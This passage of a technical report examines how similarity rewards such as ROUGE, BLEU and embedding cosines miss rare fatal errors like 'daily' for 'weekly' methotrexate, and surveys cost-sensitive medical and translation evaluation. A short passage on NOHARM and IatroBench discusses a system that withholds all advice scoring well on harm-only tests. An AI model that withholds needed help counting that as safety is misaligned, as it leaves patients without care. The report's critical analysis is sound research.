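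The same weakness affects a grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. The grader works much like a similarity reward, accepting an answer if its cosine similarity with a reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Frias also read the test suites of four components in such toolkits, and none of them included a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

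To separate a bad cutoff from a bad score, one needs a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual choice. Take every possible pair of one faithful rewrite $f$ and one reversal $r$, with scores $s(f)$ and $s(r)$. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the faithful one scores higher, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\#\{s(f)>s(r)\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{s(f)=s(r)\}}{N_f\,N_r}$$

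Here $N_f$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of faithful rewrites and reversals. With ten of each there are 100 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.79 means the faithful rewrite scored higher than the reversal in 79 of them. Random scores give 0.5. A value of 0 means every reversal outscored every faithful rewrite.

On the guard's two sets of test texts, the AUROC for negated instructions was 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than chance. For changed quantities and units it was 0.16 and 0.07, so a rewrite with the wrong quantity or unit usually scored as more faithful than a good one. The AUROC for weakening "must" to "should" was about as low, at 0 and 0.125.

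### Wording mistaken for meaning

An AUROC far below 0.5 is odd, because a score that ignored meaning should land near 0.5. Frias attributes the inversion to people changing only a word or two when they reverse an instruction, but most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and full restatements about 0.06. Answers A and B show a milder form of the same pattern, with indices of 0.95 and 0.50 against the pharmacist's note.

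A test built from such texts can't tell whether a score responds to the meaning or the wording. Frias therefore varied the two separately. The table shows the design with made-up variants of the study-drug instruction:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the study drug from any participant who mentions chest tightness" | "Nobody with a tight chest should get a dose" |
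| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "People with a tight chest should still get their dose" |

The full set has 80 pairs across two tasks. Each task has ten original texts, with one variant of each text per cell. Frias ran nine configurations of seven embedding models on the set.

When reversals with high overlap were compared with restatements with low overlap, as happens in natural writing, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04. When the texts had similar overlap, AUROC rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. The configuration in the drift guard was near chance, at 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other. But the two strongest models did well in the comparison that matters most, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 between reversals and paraphrases that both kept most of the original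 wording.

The claim that embeddings can't represent a reversal is therefore wrong. Frias made a similar mistake during the study. For a while, a headline finding was that reversals moved the vector less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. But when overlap was held equal, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The unequal comparison is the relevant one for a similarity reward, though, because a model in training produces answers like A and B, which differ in overlap. A strong embedding model might well rank answer A below a light paraphrase of the note, but nothing in the audit suggests that it would rank answer A below answer B. Setting a threshold doesn't solve this, because the best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap texts differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

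### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tried three repairs on two sets of the drift guard's test texts. One set came from within the project, and the other came from a separate writing session with no access to the first. In the table, 0.5 is chance level.

| Repair | Project's own texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to one of the two strongest embedding models | 0.485 | 0.433 |
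| Combine the cosine with the Jaccard index | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the second repair would work. It adjusts for word overlap, so it works only if the relation between overlap and meaning is stable. In the project's own texts, the faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50. In the new texts, they ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and the adjustment no longer fitted. A team that tested only on its own examples would have adopted the second or third repair.

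The third result is more surprising, because a model of the same kind did best on the patient-call transcripts that Ellis and colleagues studied. But the new set had only ten faithful rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the repair could be useless or modestly useful.

The rest of the audit is also small. Each cell has ten pairs per task, and most of the confidence intervals for single cells include chance. A language model generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions, and one person labeled them. Only one deployed system got a full audit. A model in an isolated session, not an independent person, did the separate writing session. The inversion under natural wording is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the ranking of embedding models may not hold.

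### Missing information or a poor reading of it

The cosines may be high because the vector doesn't contain the changed word's meaning, or because it contains that meaning in a form that barely affects the cosine. In the second case, for example, a vector of length 1 might have one coordinate, with a value of 0.1, that records whether the sentence is negated. If negation flips the sign of that coordinate and changes nothing else, the cosine between the two versions is $1-2(0.1)^2=0.98$, the same as for the grant sentence. A program that read only that coordinate would still always tell the two versions apart.

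Nastase and Merlo found that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to what real vectors contain. In two of their four models, the average of a sentence's token vectors was almost at right angles to the special marker's vector for the same sentence, so their cosine was close to zero. But simple classifiers, which learn how much weight to give each coordinate, did about equally well with either vector on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In a third model, the two vectors were close together but the classifiers' results were very different. These are fairly small models from the BERT family, and the tasks mostly tested grammar and general meaning, not doses.

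Models that match text with images provide more direct evidence about negation. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a request for pictures with "no X" ranked images almost exactly as a request for "a X" did. For these "no X" requests, images without the object outscored images with it only about 12% of the time. The text vectors contained a negation signal that pointed in a similar direction for different objects. When the team amplified the part of the vector that the named object didn't account for, the figure rose to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", that part of the vector pointed the wrong way, so amplifying it couldn't help. Image search is also quite different from comparing two medical notes.

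Working with text alone, Ralev and colleagues kept the separate token vectors and computed the cosine between every token in one sentence and every token in the other. A score based on each token's best match, much like BERTScore, rated near-miss sentences as almost identical. A small neural network trained on such cases could tell the sentences apart when given the whole grid of cosines. The grid therefore contained the information needed to distinguish them before the score reduced it to best matches.

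The evidence on numbers points more toward information missing from the vectors. Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to reweight the coordinates, which should have helped if the vectors held the quantities in a form that the cosine didn't capture. The mean tau rose by only 0.03, and no model got above 0.52. Deng and colleagues also tried to recover numbers from the vectors, but their results can't be interpreted because adjusted $R^2$, their measure of fit, was above 1 for every model. This happens when there are more coordinates than test answers.

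Kersting and colleagues used an embedding model with a decoder that turns vectors back into text. They added a little random noise to the vector of a sentence that estimated a cost at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million. All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million and most of the wording, but none had the range right. Some gave $77 to $87 million, and one gave $7,700 to $8,700. The vector still encoded the numbers, but noise corrupted them much more easily than the topic.

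The missed negations are therefore better explained by cosine similarity failing to reflect information that the vector contains, while for numbers the vector itself seems to contain too little information or to encode it too imprecisely. The conclusion about numbers is more tentative, because a linear model may miss information that a more complex one could recover.

How to repair an embedding reward depends on whether the embedding contains information about the change. If it does, further training might bring that information out, but it can also make the model worse at other tasks. Ralev and colleagues trained four embedding models on sentences with small changes that reversed or altered the meaning. This lowered the cosines for negated sentences, as intended, but it also worsened ordinary search, by 8% to 9% for three of the models and 40% for the fourth. If the embedding lacks the information,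 reweighting can't restore it, and a program has to check the text itself. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend this for negated findings, with a rule that records whether a tumor is present as a separate category instead of relying on the cosine.

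## What training on a similarity reward does with a rare fatal error

Answer A loses only 0.025 on ROUGE-1 for telling a patient to take methotrexate daily. That small loss can still matter in training, because the usual method compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The effect of the wrong word therefore depends on the model's other answers.

### From scores to advantages

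The method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and a program gives each answer a reward. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage. In the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

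$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so "water" counts as much as "weekly". For each token, the procedure tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho\,a_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,a_i\big)$$

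where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common choice, there is nothing to gain from making a token in a good answer more than 20% likelier in one round, so a single unlucky group does limited damage. A further term usually discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

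Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward when a group has no large ones. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, describes this as emphasizing the differences among answers to the same prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that advantages grow when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The division also removes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the advantages unchanged.

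### Two groups of eight

Suppose the reward is ROUGE-1. In one group, the model writes the pharmacist's note word for word seven times and answer A once. In another, it writes answer A once and seven safe rewordings that each score 0.60.

| Other seven answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of answer A | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the note (1.0) | 0.997 | 0.008 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
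| Safe rewordings (0.60) | 0.647 | 0.124 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The two advantages are equal in size because the gap cancels out when the distance from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. If one answer differs from seven equal ones by $d$, it lies $7d/8$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{7}/8$, so its advantage is plus or minus $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, whatever $d$ is. This is also the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, so even a reward with heavy penalties for severe errors could not push an answer's advantage below −2.65.

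In the first group, a similarity reward does what the hospital would want. All eight answers begin "Take methotrexate 10 mg once", and because the eight advantages add up to zero, their effects on these shared words cancel. The next word is "weekly" in seven answers and "daily" in one, and the update favors "weekly". But in the same group, an answer with the harmless change of "mg" to "milligrams" would also score 0.975 and get the same advantage of −2.65.

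In the second group, training makes all of answer A more likely, including the word "daily", and makes seven safe answers less likely. Replacing one of the seven with an exact copy of the note would help very little. The copy would get +1.81 and answer A would get +1.66, so training would reinforce both.

Real groups are usually more mixed. Suppose the eight rewards run from 0.55 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. The best answer has an advantage of 1.53. If a fatal one-word error lowered that answer's reward by 0.025, its advantage would fall to 1.39, still the highest in the group.

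Training can miss the error even when the answers in a group are otherwise identical. Suppose the model has settled on answer B's wording but writes "every day" instead of "every week" in one of eight answers. Neither "week" nor "day" appears in the pharmacist's note, so all eight answers score 0.65 on ROUGE-1. Every advantage is then zero (programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the group. So training on word overlap reliably discourages the error only when little else in the group varies and the wrong word replaces one that the reference contains.

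### One error in 1,000 answers

If the model writes "daily" once in 1,000 answers, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance ($1-0.999^8$) of containing the error. Eliminating the error would raise the mean ROUGE-1 reward by only 0.000025, as calculated earlier. Replacing answer B's wording with the pharmacist's would raise it by 0.35, or 14,000 times as much. Nearly all the possible gain in reward therefore comes from changing the wording.

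On average, the reward still favors the correct word. If the error is equally likely in every wording, answers with "weekly" score at least as high as otherwise identical answers with "daily", and training on enough groups would make the error rarer. But a training run may not contain enough groups. A run with 100,000 prompts, 100 of them about methotrexate, and eight answers per prompt produces 800 methotrexate answers, and there is a 45% chance that none contains the error. Even a perfect scorer couldn't correct an error that never came up. When the error does come up, a similarity reward may still give the answer containing it a positive advantage.

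### Training on embeddings

Developers have used similarity rewards for chat, translation, headlines, medical reasoning and even code patches because the scores take little compute and are graded. Graded scores are especially useful in GRPO. If every answer in a group fails, an all-or-nothing reward leaves no differences to learn from, but a similarity score can nearly always rank the answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict an approved answer to each prompt, token by token. Developers already have large collections of these prompts and answers, and Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) used them differently in *RLSR*. Their models wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward for each was the cosine similarity between its embedding and the approved answer's. They trained three models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of 100,000 prompts.

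The smallest model did well on AlpacaEval, a test in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. After training with the similarity reward on one of the datasets, it won 26.3% of comparisons when a small embedding model computed the reward and 30.4% when a large one did. It won 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and up to 31.9% after fine-tuning followed by the similarity reward.

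The gains were uneven, however. IFEval tests exact requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.0 on it before training and 58.4 after fine-tuning on the other dataset. With the similarity reward alone, it scored 20.6 or 13.7, depending on the embedding model. This model seems to have learned almost nothing about exact requirements from the similarity reward, although the two Qwen models in the study came much closer to the scores of their fine-tuned versions. The small embedding model also processes only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so an error after that point has no effect on the reward.

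In the Tibetan experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with a threshold on the cosine and rescaled the values above it. With a threshold of 0.6, rescaling turns a gap of 0.01 into one of 0.025, but it enlarges every other gap above the threshold by the same factor, so small errors don't count for more relative to large ones. When all eight answers are above the threshold and use a consistent script, their advantages are the same as without rescaling. Answers at or below the threshold all get zero for similarity, so a fatal error can't lower their similarity reward any further.

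Training on the similarity reward raised BLEU for translation between Tibetan and Chinese from 0.40 to 0.45. Supervised fine-tuning on all the data reached 0.60, and the automated judge preferred its translations 59.2% of the time, against 33.5% for the similarity-trained model. But the similarity-trained model lost less of its earlier ability, averaging 47.0 on a test of Chinese reading comprehension, while the fine-tuned model averaged 41.8.

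Zhang and colleagues also tried BLEU in place of the cosine, keeping the reward for consistent script. Average similarity to the references fell from 0.72 to 0.64. This comparison is biased toward the cosine reward, because the researchers measured success with the same kind of score.

### Training on word overlap

Chang and colleagues got better results from BLEU on general instructions. They kept the 5,000 of 50,000 prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, then ran GRPO with groups of eight. The model's answers to these prompts began far from the references, so its groups probably looked more like the second worked example than the first.

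A control with random rewards showed that the improvement came from BLEU. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 34.3 on the four instruction tests before training, 35.3 after training on random rewards and 44.6 after training on BLEU. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. On an automatic test of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model beat both the fine-tuned model and the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets.

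After training on BLEU, the seven-billion-parameter model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and a three-billion-parameter model did so 51.6% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so copying them can't explain this. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency the models already had. If so, training can make a feature more common even when the reward doesn't favor it, perhaps because the feature happens to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. A wrong word could become more common in the same way, although it usually lowers the reward.

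*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* reports much worse results for word overlap. The paper introduces PrefBERT, a small model that takes an answer and its reference together and predicts how a person would rate the answer from 1 to 5. Its developers trained it on about 19,000 rated examples and used the prediction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as a GRPO reward with groups of four. They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a conventional reward model with three billion parameters. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5:

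| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Conventional reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

By this measure, training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse. But human raters gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 37.8% of the larger model's answers before this training, about 41.5% after training on either score, and 51.0% after training on PrefBERT. They disliked the answers from the model trained with the conventional reward model. Those answers averaged 710 words.

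ROUGE-L rewards rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, and the paper suggests that the signal was too weak. But GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so a more likely explanation is that the differences in ROUGE-L mostly reflected wording. These results may conflict with the BLEU results because the models differed before training. Chang and colleagues mostly trained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while the PrefBERT experiments used models that already followed them and had less to gain from imitating references. Some of those references were casual Reddit answers.

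PrefBERT might penalize a wrong dose more than ROUGE-L does, because it learned from human ratings and processes both texts together. But its training examples would have to include such errors, and the paper doesn't test this.

### Adding similarity to a correctness reward

Resemblance can also do harm when a program can check the answer itself. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. They built the questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug may treat which disease. The basic reward was 1 for choosing the right option and 0 otherwise. One variant added the Jaccard index between the model's reasoning and an explanation by a stronger model. Another added credit for naming the diseases, drugs and other entities in the chain of facts behind the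 question. The untrained model got 65.0% of the test questions right, and the trained versions scored as follows:

| Training questions | Correctness only | With similarity | With key entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Adding the similarity reward lowered accuracy at all three sizes. With 3,675 test questions, the first two gaps could be due to chance, but the last is too large. Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to imitate the style of the explanations at the expense of the reasoning.

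Their listed GRPO settings suggest how this could happen. They used groups of two answers, in which the higher-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. When both answers chose the right option, the correctness reward alone would not have changed the model. With similarity added, the answer closer to the reference got +1 and the other, though equally correct, got −1. If ROUGE-1 were the only reward and answers A and B formed a group, the fatal answer would get +1 and the safe one −1.

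Giving credit for key entities worked better in a later experiment, where the model had supervised training first and wrong options carried a larger penalty. Accuracy was 82.2% with the entity credit and 79.5% without it. This credit is a form of word overlap limited to the most important terms. It ignores how those terms are related, so reasoning that called a drug safe in pregnancy could get as much credit as reasoning that called it dangerous.

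### What the studies measured

None of the five studies measured severe errors separately. They reported average ratings, preferences, benchmark accuracy or counts of factual claims. Benchmark accuracy and claim counts give every error the same weight. The results are good evidence that similarity rewards can improve typical answers, but they don't show whether the rarest and worst errors became more or less frequent. Each human evaluation covered at most 150 prompts, so it would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

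## Cost-sensitive evaluation of rare, severe errors

To catch fatal errors, an evaluation must weigh them against minor ones, for example by stating how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one error that would cause an overdose. Cost-sensitive evaluation sets these weights explicitly, according to the harm each error would do. The best system is the one with the lowest weighted total, even if it makes more errors than its rivals.

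### Expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the idea for programs that sort examples into classes. A cost matrix lists $C(i,j)$, the cost of predicting class $i$ when the true class is $j$. For an example $x$, the program should choose the class $i$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,C(i,j)$$

Suppose the hospital uses such a program to decide whether to release a discharge note or hold it for a pharmacist. Holding a note has a cost of 1, for the pharmacist's time. Releasing a note has a cost of 1,000 if it contains a fatal error and 0 if it is safe. If the probability of a fatal error is $p$, releasing the note has an expected cost of $1{,}000p$, so the program should hold every note with $p$ above 0.1%. A program that simply chose the more likely class would release a note with a 40% chance of containing a fatal error.

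The same sum can compare two systems. If a system makes $f_k$ errors of type $k$ per 1,000 outputs, and each costs $c_k$, then

$$\text{expected cost per 1,000 outputs}=\sum_k f_k\,c_k$$

Suppose system A makes 50 errors per 1,000 notes, all of them slips with a cost of 1, such as a misspelled word. System B makes only five errors, four of them slips and one a "daily" written for "weekly", which has a cost of 1,000. If no note contains more than one error, B is more accurate, with 99.5% of its notes correct compared with 95% for A. But A has the lower expected cost, because its errors cost 50 in total and B's cost 1,004.

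Accuracy also assigns a cost to each error, because it amounts to an expected cost in which every error has a cost of 1. Only the ratios between costs affect the comparison, so doubling every cost would double both totals and leave A ahead.

### Severity weights in translation

Translators already weight errors by severity. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two European research projects, annotators label each error in a translation with a type and a severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the framework, gives default penalties of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a severe one.

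In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply a version of MQM to ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten of Chinese-to-English, some human and some machine. Marking errors changed the rankings considerably. Official ratings from an earlier competition had placed one of the three human translations into German last of the ten, but MQM placed it third, ahead of every machine translation.

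Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade from their version because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to disagree about it. A major error carries a penalty of 5, a minor one usually carries 1, and only a segment too garbled to annotate carries 25. On this scale, "daily" for "weekly" would receive a fifth of the penalty for a garbled sentence, even though a patient given the garbled sentence would probably go back to the pharmacist.

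In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) restored the critical grade for biomedical texts, and 8% of the errors they collected were critical. Their dataset labels these errors, but they gave them the same score as major errors to stay compatible with earlier data.

Many schemes also divide the penalty by the length of the text. *LQM* (2026), a translation scheme derived from MQM, uses weights of 1, 5 and 25. For a translation of $L$ words whose errors have weights $s_i$, the score is

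$$\max\left(0,\ 100\left(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i}{L}\right)\right)$$

If answer A were a translation, one critical error in 40 words would reduce its score to 37.5 out of 100. The same error in a 400-word leaflet would reduce the score only to 93.75, so the score has the same weakness as ROUGE-1, though in a milder form.

The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, in *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500 for minor, major and critical errors. It divides the total by the number of characters in the sample, counting any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as 1,500. If the error type has a weight of 1, a single critical error lowers the mark from 100 to 0 in a sample of 1,500 characters or fewer, but only to 90 in a sample of 15,000. Dividing by length makes sense when a client wants to know how densely errors occur, but not when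 a single error can be fatal.

### Points and harm ratings in medicine

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, scores positive and negative points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), its makers worked with 262 physicians and collected 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model judges whether an answer meets it. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's points. The score is

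$$\frac{\sum_j z_j w_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose the criteria for the methotrexate note give 10 points for the weekly schedule, a total of 20 points for the other advice, and −10 points for recommending daily use. Answer A would earn 20 − 10 = 10 of the 30 possible points, or 33%. A reply that said only "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week" would also earn 33%. If the other advice were worth 50 points, answer A would get 67% and the short, safe reply 17%.

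Published accounts of the formula differ on whether scores can be negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores, while the pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises them to zero. Under the second version, adding further dangerous advice to an answer that already scores zero does not lower its score.

Negative criteria also miss errors that their writer did not anticipate, according to *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a study of scoring lists written by language models. The lists could be sensitive to wording. Two interchangeable consultation notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the criterion's term for a structure and the other used an accepted synonym. Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement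 in HealthBench* (2026) modeled their judgments, and 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate harm before grading any model. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The team listed plausible actions for each case, 4,249 in total, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the balance is uncertain. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it that way.

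The July 2026 version reports on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, but the grader often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it.

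Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that never recommends anything. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any real system, but would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harmful statements. *IatroBench* (2026) guards against this by using separate scales for harmful content and withheld help. A complete refusal does no harm on the first scale but gets the worst grade, 4, on the second.

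NOHARM's main score combines precision (how much of the advice was appropriate) with recall (how much of the appropriate advice the answer included), and weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. An answer that names the right drug but a different dose or duration gets half credit. Daily methotrexate could therefore earn half the credit that weekly methotrexate would, unless the physicians had separately listed the daily dose as a harmful action.

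### Sums, vetoes and worst cases

HealthBench's formula and NOHARM's main score both let an answer's merits offset a fatal error. A veto prevents this by failing the whole output. In *KWBench*, a test of professional analysis, an answer scores 0 if it fails any compulsory criterion; otherwise it starts at 0.40 and can earn up to 0.60 more for meeting optional ones. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value, however well it is written up. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to 92 questions about lung cancer. Lesser errors cost points, but a critical one, such as an incorrect dose, fails the answer whatever else it contains.

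*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied both kinds of rule to machine translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. Of 30 translations of one text, six passed under the points rule, with scores between 87 and 94, but failed under the veto rule because each contained a critical error.

A veto applied by mistake can fail a sound solution. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) penalizes a whole task when a solution breaks a hard constraint, such as a solar plant with less than the required power. An audit found two false alarms. The scoring program had treated a legitimate negative elasticity as a negative count in one case, and a missing field as a contradiction in the other. Neither mistake changed a final score, but either could have.

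*MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, reduces the risk of failing safe answers by requiring two of three judges to flag a violation before the score drops to zero. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and catches 90% of dangerous ones, and the judges err independently. If one flag were enough, the test would fail 14% of safe answers and catch 99.9% of dangerous ones. With two flags required, it would fail 0.7% of safe answers and catch 97% of dangerous ones. Judges built on similar models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

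Another option is to leave the score unchanged and report the severe error separately. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) grades harm avoidance from 1 to 5 and adds a separate flag for safety-critical errors. The evaluators write down what would trigger the flag before they see any answers, so they can't relax the standard for a fluent answer.

A separate count is useful even with a veto, because evaluators usually average the vetoed scores over many outputs. Suppose each slip takes 5% off a note's score and a fatal error reduces it to zero. Systems A and B then compare as follows:

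| Measure over 1,000 notes | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.5% | B |
| Average score with a veto | 99.75% | 99.88% | B |
| Notes that the veto fails | 0 | 1 | A |
| Cost of the worst note | 1 | 1,000 | A |
| Expected cost | 50 | 1,004 | A |

The veto can remove only one note's value from the average, so B still wins. It prevents the correct parts of a note from making up for that note's fatal error, but 999 other notes can still make up for it.

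The cost of the worst note avoids that problem but discards nearly everything else. It would be the same if system B made 20 fatal errors, and it can change completely if a judge misgrades a single note. It also tends to rise with the size of the test, because a rare error has more chances to appear. A milder version keeps only the worst of a model's several answers to each question. Worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*. This works for errors that come up fairly often, but if an error occurs once in 1,000 answers, the worst of 16 answers will contain it only 1.6% of the time.

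### Equal error rates, different tails

Severity would matter little for choosing a system if systems with the same error rate always had the same mix of mild and severe errors. Wang tested this with the 21 models in ERRORQUAKE. The benchmark summarizes each model's errors with a formula from earthquake research. If $N(M\ge m)$ is the number of errors of severity $m$ or higher, then

$$\log_{10}N(M\ge m)=a-bm$$

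With a slope $b$ of 1, errors of grade 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors of grade 2 or higher. With a smaller $b$, errors become rarer more slowly as severity increases, so a larger share of them are severe. The 21 models make 210 pairs. With scores based on human consensus, 85 of these pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for $b$ that did not overlap. With scores from model judges alone, there were 31 such pairs.

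A model with a heavier tail in this sense doesn't necessarily make more severe errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, the pair with equal error rates, have slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. Yet each made 17 errors of grade 3 or higher in roughly 4,000 questions, a rate of about 4,260 per million. At the lower thresholds, DeepSeek made fewer errors, even though its slope implies a heavier tail. The slopes are misleading here because the fitting procedure picks a different starting grade for each model. In the full results, it starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale.

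Direct counts are better evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how often they make severe errors. Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B had error rates of 59.2% and 60.7%, but Llama made three times as many errors of grade 3 or higher (9,750 per million against 3,252). After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different rates of such errors. The paper describes differences of an order of magnitude at equal accuracy, but in its table of counts, the largest gap between models within five points of each other is about 3.5-fold.

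These counts come from model judges, which often disagreed. Agreement between two judges on the same answer was 0.374 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the reliability of their average was 0.545. Single human raters reached 0.66. The judges were also too harsh. When a person checked 340 answers that the judges had graded 2, a third were correct or nearly so. In a pilot with 100 answers, the figures imply that the judges graded nine answers 3 or higher and that the human rater agreed on two. The judges missed no severe errors, but two are too few to show that they would catch others. The judges are more useful for comparing models, since the slopes from their grades ranked 15 models much as human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.89.

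*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different model judges' absolute scores agreed hardly better than chance (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In NOHARM, by contrast, the model grader agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, 0.80 against 0.78. The two results use different measures, but the tasks also differ. NOHARM's grader only has to decide whether an answer recommends a listed action, and physicians have already set the severity. It does not have to find the decisive error in free text, which is a separate problem for critical-span checkers.

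Wang set several criteria in advance and reports the ones that failed. One was that the ranking of models by slope should correlate above 0.85 with the original ranking when the severity scale was made coarser. When Wang merged the nine grades into seven, the correlation fell to 0.43, and with five grades it fell to 0.16. After a correction for harsh judging, the correlation was 0.847, narrowly missing the same threshold. The ranking therefore depends on fine distinctions between grades, and in a pilot a human rater could reliably distinguish only six of the nine.

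### What a clean test can show

The comparison of systems A and B treated their error rates as known. A hospital would have to estimate them from a test, and a rare error may not come up. If each output contains a fatal error with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ outputs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate so high that the test would have come out clean less than 5% of the time. The limit is

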